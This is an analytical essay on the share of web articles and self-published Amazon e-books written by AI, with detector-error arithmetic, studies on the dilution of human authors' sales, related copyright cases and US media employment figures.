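A company that stops hiring freelancers may keep publishing articles written by a model. For its 2026 study, Graphite randomly selected 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. It kept only articles and lists of at least 100 words dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, classified each as mainly human or mainly AI, and Graphite averaged the results.

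The share of articles written by AI reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the last quarter of that year and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. About 40,000 of the articles date from after ChatGPT's release, or roughly 3,000 a quarter, so chance alone could move a quarterly figure by nearly two points either way and hide a rise of a point a year.

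Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines. Its clients include Upwork, which earns money when companies hire people, but Graphite also builds AI tools for marketing, so its commercial interests don't all favour the same result. It has published its classifications without the articles' web addresses, so outsiders can check its calculations but not whether it classified each article correctly.

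The study replaces Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, from October 2025, which relied on a single detector. That detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written. Averaging three detectors lowered the estimated AI share by 3.3 percentage points, enough that the earlier title's claim no longer holds. The first version had AI overtaking human writers in November 2024, but the new estimate of AI's share at that time is 48%. Graphite has also moved the start of the levelling-off from May 2024 to early 2025.

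### The forecast of 90%

Half is far less than the 90% of online content that Europol, the EU's police agency, supposedly predicted for 2026. The figure comes from a passage on deepfakes in Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), which reports that experts think "as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026". Europol took the figure from a 2020 book by Nina Schick, a consultant on technology and politics, and counted media that AI had manipulated as well as generated.

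In the interview *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Schick gave a narrower version. She said some experts expected up to 90% of *audiovisual* content online to be synthetic by the end of the decade, which she called a "punchy stat". A count of articles cannot test that forecast, because it covers only audiovisual content and is about 2030.

In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls making a bolder prediction five years earlier, that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025. He runs Synthesia, which sells AI video, and still expects the share to approach 95% in the coming years.

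### How detector errors could hide a rise

The articles that a detector flags include the AI articles it catches and the human ones it gets wrong. If *s* is the share of AI articles it catches and *f* the share of human articles it wrongly flags, then:

true AI share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The table applies this to a flagged share of 50%. The middle column uses a false-positive rate of 4%, close to that of Graphite's first detector, and the last column uses 1.7%, the average for the three newer detectors.

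| AI articles caught | True share, 4% false positives | True share, 1.7% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 48.9% | 50.2% |
| 95% | 50.5% | 51.8% |
| 90% | 53.5% | 54.7% |
| 80% | 60.5% | 61.7% |
| 70% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

Missed AI articles affect this estimate much more than false positives, which make little difference. If detectors caught 95% of AI articles in early 2025 and only 80% a year later, the measured share could stay at 50% while the actual share rose to about 60%.

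Some detectors have deteriorated much more than that. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a system that samples 15 pages from a website to judge whether AI wrote most of its text. It uses Binoculars, an open detector that measures how predictable the wording is. In 2025 the system missed about 2% of test sites from Wix's AI website builder. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the system missed all 67 new test sites. It also missed every site the researchers made with GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other recent models.

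Among real websites first archived in late 2022, the system classified 2.0% as mostly AI-written. The share rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and then dipped, and He and Govindan suspect it dipped because the system missed text from newer models.

Graphite's detectors seem much less vulnerable. Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages that He and Govindan gave it, half of them from the new Wix sites. At the error rates Graphite measured on models from 2025 and early 2026, if 49.9% of articles are flagged, about 50% are AI-written. But Graphite generated its test articles with a single set of instructions and did not try to disguise them. When researchers reworked AI abstracts to sound human, Pangram and GPTZero missed nearly all of them. For the true share to have reached 60% by March 2026, Graphite's detectors would have had to miss about 18% of AI articles, which is possible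 only if many publishers disguise their text.

### New articles and all pages

Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of all pages in Common Crawl contained text that AI had generated or edited. The estimated share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

AI's share of the archive can rise while its share of new articles stays flat, as a rough calculation shows. These figures imply that the archive share was about 11% in January 2025. If new pages replace a quarter of the archive each year and AI writes half of them, that share would rise to 21% after one year and 28% after two, close to the measured path. The replacement rate is invented, and the archive includes many languages and kinds of page that Graphite left out.

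Studies disagree more about how much of the web is AI-written. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* puts the AI share of English-language pages at 10% in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put it at 33% for English-only pages a month later, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same open version of Pangram. Pew reports the share of pages flagged as AI, without correcting for detector errors. It flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, while the other team flagged 4.5% of early English-only pages, so Pew probably used a stricter threshold that misses more AI text. That would explain the whole gap only if Pew's detector caught just 28% or so of AI pages. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with little text, which may explain part of the difference.

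Pew's estimate rises to over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) similarly classified about 35% of newly published English websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite's figure may be higher because it counts only pages with article markup, code that identifies a page as an article to search engines. Publishers who compete for search traffic have the most reason to add this markup, so 50% may be too high for new web writing in general.

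Counting the words and punctuation that AI models favour, instead of using a detector, does not settle whether AI writing on the web is still increasing. In Pew's samples, words such as "delve" were about as common in January 2026 as two years earlier, while em dashes had become more than twice as common. The word counts suggest a plateau and the em dash counts suggest rapid growth, probably because the models' writing habits had changed.

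### Mixed authorship and missing pages

Many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite counts the 6.4% of articles that GPTZero labeled "mixed" as AI. Counting them as human would lower the three-detector average by about two points. Graphite did not test how its detectors classify AI drafts that a person has edited. Detectors can disagree sharply about joint work. When Visokay and colleagues tested 258 texts that people had written with current models, the open version of Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%.

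Estimates depend even more on what counts as an AI-written article. A 2025 study by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, found at least some AI content in 74% of new pages (cited by He and Govindan). The number of articles with some AI content can therefore keep rising while the number written mainly by AI stays flat.

Common Crawl also omits pages behind logins, inside apps and on sites that block its crawler, which excludes much of social media. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out that some paywalled sites block the crawler, so Graphite's data may undercount human-written articles. Blocking could also distort the trend. If an archive holds 50 human and 50 AI articles and 10 of the human ones are then blocked, the AI share rises to 56% even though the mix of published articles hasn't changed. If many more publishers of human-written articles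 blocked the crawler during 2025, the true AI share could have fallen while the measured share stayed flat.

### Explanations for the levelling-off

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* is the main evidence for poor search performance as the cause. The agency collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and classified 86% of the articles as human-written and 14% as AI-written. Graphite's *AI Content & Search* had put the AI share at 12% in May 2024, but it used a different detector, so the two figures do not show that the share rose.

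Comparing AI's 14% share of search results with its 50% share of new articles overstates any disadvantage AI articles have in search rankings, because search results include articles of every age. If 70% of the ranking articles were from before ChatGPT, and AI had written half of the rest, AI's share would be 15% even if Google treated AI and human articles alike.

The order of the results is better evidence. AI wrote only 7% of the articles in first place. When Graphite picked one AI and one human article for the same search term, the human one tended to rank higher. Some of the human articles' lead may be due to age, since older articles have had longer to collect links. He and Govindan found almost no difference on Bing, where the median rank was 12 for mostly AI-written sites and 11 for others.

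Poor ranking may not deter publishers, because an article that costs $2 to generate and earns $5 is worth publishing even if few people find it.

Another possible explanation is that the publishers who want AI articles have already switched to them. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 80% of mostly AI-written sites, compared with 60% of other sites, and few personal or organisational sites were mostly AI-written. Visokay and colleagues estimate an AI share of 29.5% on .com pages but only about 6% on .edu and .gov pages. If universities, public bodies and hobbyists mostly keep writing their own text, the AI share will level off once commercial publishers have switched. English-language articles could be near that point while other languages are still catching up. On pages with no English, the AI share was only 17% and still rising.

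Sites that adopt AI tend to publish more, so saturation depends on their output as well as on how many sites adopt it. Among established sites in Bing's results, those that had switched to AI typically had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before, while other sites had 0.7 times as many. Even if no more sites switched, the AI share would therefore keep rising unless those already using AI had also stopped increasing their output.

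Publishing may also have become less rewarding for everyone. Search engines now often answer a question with an AI summary above the links, and readers who are satisfied with the summary don't open any article, whether written by a human or AI. Graphite did not measure visits to either kind. Axios cites a Pew survey in which 20% of users found AI search summaries very or extremely useful and 6% trusted them a lot. Publishers may still lose visitors, since people may accept a summary they only half trust to avoid opening a link. If summaries reduce clicks on every result by the same proportion, most of the lost visits would have gone to human-written articles, because they make up most of the results.

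A loss of readers would not by itself keep the AI share flat. Suppose a human article costs $200 and earns $250, while an AI article costs $2 and earns $10. If both lose 30% of their visits, their earnings fall to $175 and $7. The human article now loses money and the AI article still makes a profit, so publishers would drop human articles first and the AI share would rise. The share could stay flat only if something else, such as poor ranking, also held AI articles back.

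Saturation among English-language commercial publishers seems the most plausible main reason the AI share has stayed at about 50%, with search ranking as a contributor. Counts of new articles would help to test this, because the share would stay the same if the numbers of AI-written and human-written articles both doubled or both halved.

### Prose quality and writers' hours

All of these explanations could hold even if the prose were still improving. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted sites resembled one another 33% more in meaning than other sites did, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant link between the spread of AI text and factual errors or a more uniform style, though with only 33 monthly samples they could have missed a weak one. They did not compare newer models with older ones.

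The share also doesn't measure how much work human writers have lost. He and Govindan found 18 websites that shared an advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts in total, each site on a narrow subject such as eggs. At $200 a post, human writers would have cost $58 million. The owner would almost certainly never have hired them, so these posts raise the count of AI articles but take very few commissions from human writers.

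AI articles are more likely to have displaced a writer on sites that used to publish human writing. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, and in 14% of them the later pages looked distinctly more machine-written. About 1% would show that pattern by chance. One site about employee benefits kept the same author's name and the same topics, but its later posts were more formulaic and about a fifth shorter. The archive does not show whether the site had paid a freelancer for the earlier posts or whether the owner had written them and now saves time.

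## Self-published fiction on Amazon

E-books provide better evidence of writers' earnings than web archives, which record only what people publish. Amazon shows each book's sales rank and number of reader ratings, and large publishers track daily sales. Anyone can list an e-book through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing service at almost no cost and without an editor's approval. Authors must tell Amazon if a book contains AI-generated text, but Amazon does not tell customers.

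Two studies use these records and seem to disagree about whether AI books harm human authors. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that authors active before ChatGPT still publish as many books without AI as they used to. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that genre novels without AI text now earn less than they did in 2023. Three members of the second team also ran the experiment on fine-tuned imitations of famous authors.

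### Three times as many new books

Amazon listed about 100,000 new English-language e-books a month between 2020 and mid-2022, and over 300,000 a month by late 2025. Growth was fastest in non-fiction. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, new travel titles increased 9.1-fold, self-help 5.3-fold and romance 3.1-fold, according to the May 2026 version of Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*.

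To estimate how many of these books contain AI text, the economists ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books and counted a book as AI unless it was classified as fully human. The AI share was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. A rough estimate without a detector is similar. If people still released 100,000 books a month without AI, and AI accounted for all the growth to 300,000, the AI share would be 67%.

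The economists lacked sales figures for most of these books, so they used the number of reader ratings, estimating how many each book would have six years after release. AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month, and their star ratings were lower.

Much of that gap reflects differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. In eight narrower categories, more than 40% of books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI writing, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had started earlier. Among the earlier authors, those who had sold poorly were the most likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI and human books by the same author, little more than a third of the gap remained.

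The same comparison offers some evidence that AI writing is improving. In 2023, an author's AI books got about 35% fewer ratings than the same author's other books, and the difference shrank over the next two years. Authors' experience with AI did not explain the change, so the economists attribute it to better models. The number of ratings measures how widely a book is read rather than how well it is written, and authors may have edited later AI drafts more carefully. Still, the data reflect ordinary readers' own choices of books, which is rare in research on the quality of AI prose.

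### How much readers gained

Consumer surplus is the benefit buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Reimers and Waldfogel inferred each book's appeal from how many people read it, then compared the surplus from all new books with the surplus from only those written by humans.

The result depends on what people would do if the AI books did not exist. Some would read a human book instead, and others would watch television. A number called σ describes this, where 0 means that AI books take no readers from human ones and 1 means that they take all their readers from them. When people buy only a tiny share of the books on offer, the model simplifies to:

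gain in surplus ≈ (1 / (1 − *s*))^(1 − σ) − 1

Here *s* is AI books' share of all reading. If *s* is 12% and σ is 0.443, the value the economists used, readers gain about 7%, or about 3% if σ is 0.75 instead.

The first version, from January 2026, suggested that AI books would raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half in the long run. The May version estimated the gain at 7% for 2025. The latest revision says AI books raised it "only modestly", a safer conclusion given how much the estimate has changed. The blog Conversable Economist also points out that the gain depends on readers being able to ignore the bad books easily.

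The method that implies a gain for readers also implies some displacement of human authors. In the simplified model, human books lose a share of their readers equal to 1 − (1 − *s*)^σ, or about 5.5% with the same numbers. This figure follows from the model's assumptions and is not a measurement.

### Sales of 14,419 genre novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues randomly sampled self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, most of it romance, fantasy and crime. They left out books that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, because these hardly sell. One of the five largest US publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026. Publishers have an interest in the copyright cases that this research could influence, and the agreement with the publisher bars the team from releasing the sales data for others to check.

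The researchers ran Pangram on the full text of each book, one chapter at a time. A book's score is the percentage of passages the detector did not classify as human-written. The table covers each book's launch period, which includes any advance orders and the first 90 days on sale.

| Passages flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of top 5% of sellers |
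|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The average book with more than 25% AI text sold about half as many copies as the average book with none. The pattern holds at other cut-offs. Books with more than 50% AI text made up 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of sales.

The middle group is hard to interpret. Some of its authors may have used AI for a few scenes, which a preview could easily miss, and others may not have used it at all. Pangram's reported false-positive rate is only 0.04%, but a single flagged passage moves a book out of the human group. If a novel has 200 passages and each has a 0.04% chance of a false flag, about 8% of human-written novels will have at least one.

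Books with more than 25% AI text accounted for almost no sales in early 2023 but about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The 12.1% in the table is lower because it covers the whole period. Both figures leave out books published before 2023, nearly all of which were written without AI. If those older books still account for half of all genre fiction sales, the AI share of the whole market is closer to 10%.

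By mid-2026, books with at least some AI text also held about 40% of the top 25 places in their genres. These rankings include only the sampled books, so a top 25 place is much easier to get than on Amazon's own lists.

### Dilution and its arithmetic

The quarterly totals seem to show dilution, the fall in earnings per work in a crowded market. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of sampled books that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, while their combined revenue grew 8.9-fold. Average revenue per selling book therefore fell by about 54%.

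Readers spent far more on these books than before, so authors as a group did not lose revenue. Copies sold grew 7.3-fold, but revenue grew more, so the average price per copy rose by about 22%. These totals show no general fall in prices, though Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that readers may benefit from lower ones.

The 54% figure is a poor measure of the harm from AI, because books usually sell best when they are new. The sample begins in January 2023, so every book in it was new in the first quarter, but by early 2026 most were one to three years old.

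Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $400 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 books earn $100,000. In the thirteenth, 100 new books earn $100,000 and 1,200 older ones earn $480,000. The number of books has grown 13-fold and revenue 5.8-fold, so revenue per book has fallen 55%, from $1,000 to $446, solely because most of the books are now older.

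Releases increased in the actual market. The number of sampled books released since January 2023 had grown 38.3-fold by early 2026, compared with the 13-fold growth expected at a constant release rate. But revenue per book fell both because more books were sharing the revenue and because books earn less as they age, and the quarterly totals aren't enough to separate the two effects.

### Comparing the first 90 days

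Counting sales only during each book's launch period avoids this problem because it compares all books at the same age. For a novel released in May 2023 and one released in May 2025, the count includes advance orders and the first 90 days of sales.

Average launch revenue still fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases, in six of eight genres for all books and in seven of eight for books with no AI text. The second comparison matters more for human writers, because thousands of unwanted AI books would lower the average for all books even if human-written books earned as much as before.

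The timing fits dilution less well. Launch revenue rose in 2024 for books with and without AI text, even though the number of releases was growing quickly. A steady increase in competition should have caused a steadier fall. Readers' spending may have grown faster than the number of books in 2024 and more slowly in 2025, or something unrelated to AI may have raised and then lowered demand.

The group of books without AI text may also have changed. If successful authors start using AI, their books leave the group and its average falls even if nobody else earns less. Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker sellers adopt AI more readily, which would push the average up. AI books that the detector misses, such as those reworked to sound human, could also lower the average.

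Fantasy and horror, which form a single genre in the study, are the main evidence against a general slump. AI text appeared in this genre last and remained least common there, and launch revenue for the genre's books without AI text rose by 35%. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a market-wide decline would have affected this genre too. This is reasonable, but the argument relies on one genre out of eight, and fantasy may have become more popular.

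Books without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, and about 63% in those with the most. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because part of the gap would appear even if readers chose at random from a list with more AI books. AI books also became more common over time, so the comparison is partly between earlier and later months. The researchers describe all of these results as associations and do not claim to have proved a cause.

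### Kindle Unlimited

Many self-published novels are available through Kindle Unlimited, which lets subscribers borrow as many books as they like for a monthly fee paid to Amazon. Trying an unknown author costs a subscriber nothing extra, which should help AI-written books.

The results are consistent with this. In genres where more titles are available through the service, human books' lead over AI-heavy ones was smaller by 8.5 percentage points in share of sales and 8.4 points in share of revenue. But the researchers compared only the genres with the most and the fewest subscription titles, out of eight, so some other difference between those genres could be the cause. Their data also do not separate borrowed books from purchased ones. If a loan counts as a sale at full price, the revenue figures are too high for books that people mostly borrow.

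AI books can also reduce authors' earnings through Amazon's subscription service, which pays authors from a monthly fund according to how many pages subscribers read. Suppose the fund is $50 million and subscribers read 10 billion pages. Authors then earn half a cent per page, or $1.50 when someone finishes a 300-page novel. If subscribers read another billion pages of AI books and Amazon does not increase the fund, the novel's author earns $1.36 per reader, which is 9% less, even if just as many people read the novel.

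### Prolific producers and high earners

The AI novelist known as Coral Hart reportedly published more than 200 romance novels in a single year, or about one every two days, and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of about 250 per novel. At a hypothetical $4 a copy, each novel would bring in $1,000 before Amazon's share. Few people could live on that if each novel took six months to write, but it is a good return on two days' work. Amazon limits how many books an author may upload in a day, to three according to press reports, which would still allow more than 1,000 a year.

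Most authors who try AI do not become so prolific. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 author names after their first book with more than 25% AI text, and 311 (38%) published more per month than before. Of the 385 who released another such book, 287 did. This second figure will tend to be high because it leaves out everyone who tried AI once and stopped.

The author name with the highest sales brought in $1.7 million over 12 months from only eight AI-heavy books. The best-selling single title made $643,000 from 80,431 sales. These figures are what customers paid, so the authors received less. Such books compete individually with human bestsellers, unlike hundreds of titles that fill a shop and sell a few copies each. Some may owe much of their success to a skilled author, since a book counts as AI-heavy once slightly more than a quarter of its text is AI-generated.

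### Rare phrases from existing books

The researchers also tested whether successful AI books borrow unusual wording. They looked for sequences of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. They then calculated how much of each novel these phrases covered.

Rare phrases covered 45.0% of the words in the 50 highest-earning AI-heavy books and 37.7% in the 50 highest-earning books without AI text. For the top 200 in each group, the figures were 41.6% and 37.2%. In 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes, the figure was 19.1%. For the top 200, the gap between self-published books without AI text and the prize books was therefore about four times the gap between AI-heavy books and those without AI text.

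Many of the shared phrases are probably stock expressions in genre fiction, such as "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", which appears in an AI book. A romance writer could write that without having seen the earlier book it matches, and that earlier book may itself be AI-written. The measure adds up small overlaps with many books and cannot show that a model copied any particular one.

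AI-heavy books with more of these phrases earned more. Those with ten times the revenue had, on average, 7.6 percentage points more coverage. The link for human books was too weak to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two links was not quite statistically significant. Readers may like familiar phrasing, or the more successful AI authors may work in genres or styles that use more of it, though the link remained after controlling for genre.

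### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies found that AI books are numerous and sell less on average than human ones, though the gap has been narrowing. Their findings on human books differ more. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of human books and the number of ratings each receives have stayed about the same, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found lower launch revenue for human books in most genres.

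The studies measure different things in different markets. Reimers and Waldfogel cover all 30 of Amazon's book categories, including cookery and law, and many of the human books come from traditional publishers. Losses among self-published romance authors might not show up in an average that broad. The ratings data include an estimate of how many ratings each recent book will receive, whereas the sales data show what customers had already bought.

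The finding that established authors have kept writing comes from a still narrower set of books. Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors' careers in eight subcategories, four of them non-fiction. One of the other four is fantasy, where human novels were earning more anyway. The only romance subcategory is romantasy, a mixture of romance and fantasy.

Even in the same market, authors could publish as much as before and earn less. If an author writes four novels a year without AI and earnings per novel fall from $5,000 to $4,000, annual income falls from $20,000 to $16,000 while the number of books stays the same. According to Reimers and Waldfogel, established authors have released more books in total while their output without AI has stayed stable, so the extra books contain AI. If the author in this example added two AI-assisted novels that earned $2,500 each, annual income would rise to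 $21,000. Neither study measures authors' total incomes or counts the people who might have become novelists if AI had not crowded the market.

Artists seem to have reacted differently. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a site where people share drawings, after the launch of a prominent AI image generator. Illustrators who did not mainly use AI posted significantly less, especially if they drew characters that AI users also favoured. Comic artists, who must keep a style consistent across many images, were less affected. Novelists must also stay consistent, over hundreds of pages, which may have protected them so far.

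### Market dilution in court

Dilution matters in copyright law because market harm counts against fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Chhabria held that training Meta's models on the authors' books was highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose. This favoured Meta, but the judge suggested that market dilution could outweigh it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models Is Fair Use* (2025). Meta won because the authors had not produced evidence of dilution. The judge added that the ruling did not mean Meta's use of the books was lawful, according to Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026).

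Another California judge, William Alsup, rejected the idea the same month in a case against Anthropic. There was no evidence that the company's models had produced infringing text, and he held that copyright law does not recognise competition from new, non-infringing books as a harm, according to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use*. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, but the settlement concerned pirated copies of books and did not decide whether AI novels harm the market for human ones.

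Judge Chhabria wanted to know whether AI and human books compete, how much that competition reduces sales of human books, and whether the effect is likely to grow. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer the kind of evidence that was missing in 2025, showing that the books compete on Amazon and that AI's share of sales has grown. Their evidence on lost sales is weaker because it is only a correlation.

A court would also need to know how much of the harm comes from copying the disputed books. Models trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write romance novels too. Suppose AI books reduced human authors' launch revenue by 20%, and models trained without the disputed books would have reduced it by 15%. Copying would then account for 5 of the 20 percentage points. Neither study estimates this share.

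The next important ruling may come in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined cases of authors, the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide on fair use without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Outside groups have filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss dilution (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The US government is among those supporting fair use. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists the briefs that OpenAI has publicised.

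Publishers argue that they could lose revenue and visibility to a flood of AI-generated books built on their own titles. Entertainment unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would worry genre novelists on Amazon. The Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use and employs Kang, calls this dilution ordinary competition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that *Bridgerton*'s author has no right to keep other romance novels off the market. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that copyright gives rights to individual authors and is a poor fit for a speculative harm to authors as a group.

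That objection is serious for the novelists in the case, including George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. The best evidence of dilution concerns self-published authors, and Martin writes fantasy, where human novels have been earning more. He and Picoult would have to show that their own books lost sales, or persuade the judge that losses across the market are enough.

The case against Meta also continues. In July 2026 Judge Chhabria refused to let the authors appeal early because he preferred to send the question to the higher court together with other cases (Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). Their request did not challenge his finding on dilution (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit*, 2026). A hearing on their remaining claims, about the sharing of pirated copies, is due in February 2027 (AI Law Wiki's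 *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*). Another 292 authors have since sued Meta in five nearly identical cases, and their lawyers expect the total to reach 1,000 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World). Unlike the authors who lost in 2025, the new plaintiffs can cite sales data.

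## Jobs in US publishing, newsrooms and film

Employment in American media has fallen sharply since ChatGPT's release, but much of the fall continues a decline that began long before. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) reports that US creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Losses this large and prolonged had previously come only with the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

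Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. In-person entertainment grew over the same period. Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, considers this contrast perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence, because AI can write a script or generate a song but cannot put on a live show.

Live entertainment is a poor comparison group, though, because theatres and concert venues were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022 and would probably have grown anyway. Film and publishing also had other problems, and Politano mentions mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad and audiences leaving for social media. He thinks it is extremely difficult to prove how many jobs AI has eliminated. Media companies say little about their use of AI because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights.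 The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, presents the same figures as proof that AI caused the job losses, which Politano does not claim.

### Official figures for four occupations

The table draws on four occupational profiles from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's labour statistics agency: *Writers and Authors*, *Editors*, *Technical Writers* and *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*. The job count and projection for journalists start from 2024, and those for the other occupations start from 2025.

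| Occupation | Jobs | Self-employed | Median pay, May 2025 | Projected change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 140,300 | 65% | $76,910 | 0% |
| Editors | 105,000 | 9% | $77,920 | −1% |
| Technical writers | 46,400 | not listed | $90,390 | +1% |
| Journalists | 49,300 | 16% | $62,200 | −4% |

All four occupations pay more than the national median of $50,980. Median pay for writers and authors rose 6.4% between May 2024 and May 2025, about twice as fast as the national median, while pay for technical writers fell 1.4%. Median pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if employers dismiss their lowest-paid writers.

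The projected changes in employment are close to zero, but they are weak evidence that AI will not affect these occupations. The Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and it adjusts for AI only where it sees convincing evidence of a lasting change. It warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past. It expects AI to reduce demand for writers and perhaps slow hiring of technical writers, but it attributes the outlook for editors to the decline of print and the outlook for journalists to falling advertising revenue and mergers.

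Projections also leave out losses that happened before their starting year. The previous edition started from 56,400 technical writers in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, and projected growth of 1%. The new edition also projects growth of 1%, but starts from 46,400. If both counts are right, the occupation shrank by 18% in a year. A large fall is plausible because technical writers explain products using information their employer already has, and language models are well suited to that work. But the Bureau does not design its survey of employers for year-to-year comparisons, and a change in how companies classify their staff could explain part of the gap.

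### What the figures miss about the self-employed

About 91,000 of the 140,300 jobs for writers and authors belong to self-employed people, whom the Bureau's pay survey excludes. The median pay of $76,910 therefore describes only the other 49,000 or so. Writers as a group could lose much of their income before the number of jobs fell. A freelance copywriter whose income drops from $60,000 to $25,000 still counts as one job, and the pay figures don't include the loss.

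Estimates of the number of US journalists depend heavily on the counting method. *How Many Journalists Are There in the US?* (2026), by the public relations software company BuzzStream, compares two official surveys. A survey of employers counted 41,550 journalists on payrolls in 2024, while a survey that asks households what their members do for a living found 87,160.

BuzzStream attributes the gap to freelancers, whom employers do not report. That can explain only part of it, because the Bureau's estimate for 2024 includes the self-employed and is still only 49,300. Some of the remaining 38,000 people may call themselves journalists while their employers list them under another title, such as content producer.

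The two surveys also show different trends. The payroll count fell 13% between 2023 and 2025, from 45,020 to 39,250. The household count stayed within its margin of error from 2021 to 2024, the last year it covers. A reporter who loses a newspaper job and starts a newsletter drops out of the payroll count, but the household survey still counts them as a journalist, regardless of how much the newsletter earns.

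Even the payroll figures do not clearly show a new decline. The Bureau changed its methods in 2021 and its industry categories in 2022. The count has fallen by nearly 6,000 jobs since 2023, but it is no lower than in 2021, when it was 39,080.

### Publishing jobs before and after 2022

Newspaper employment fell by more than three quarters, from 490,600 people in 1990 to 106,000 in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Book publishing jobs also fell, from 91,100 in 1997 to 54,822 in 2023, according to Publishers Weekly (2024).

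In NPR Illinois' *Bloomington-Normal not immune from journalism and media cuts* (2026), John Volk of Northwestern University's Local News Initiative attributes the decline of newspapers to lost advertising and fractured audiences. The article also describes how the hedge fund Alden bought struggling newspapers, cut their staff and sold their property. The country has lost nearly 3,500 newspapers in two decades, according to Northwestern's annual survey, reported by Poynter (2025). Some of the work moved online. Employment in internet publishing and search portals grew from 67,000 in 2007 to 206,000 in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, although many of those jobs had nothing to do with writing.

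If AI had added much to these pressures, employment should have fallen faster after 2022. The table compares the average yearly change before and after 2022, calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* and the separate series for newspapers and magazines. The magazine figures are an index in which 2017 equals 100.

| Publishers | 2012 | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly change, 2012–22 | Yearly change, 2022–25 |
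|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, magazines, books and directories | 493,000 | 269,700 | 229,500 | −5.9% | −5.2% |
| Newspapers only | 241,400 | 106,000 | 82,200 | −7.9% | −8.1% |
| Magazines only | 118.6 | 72.7 | 63.7 | −4.8% | −4.3% |

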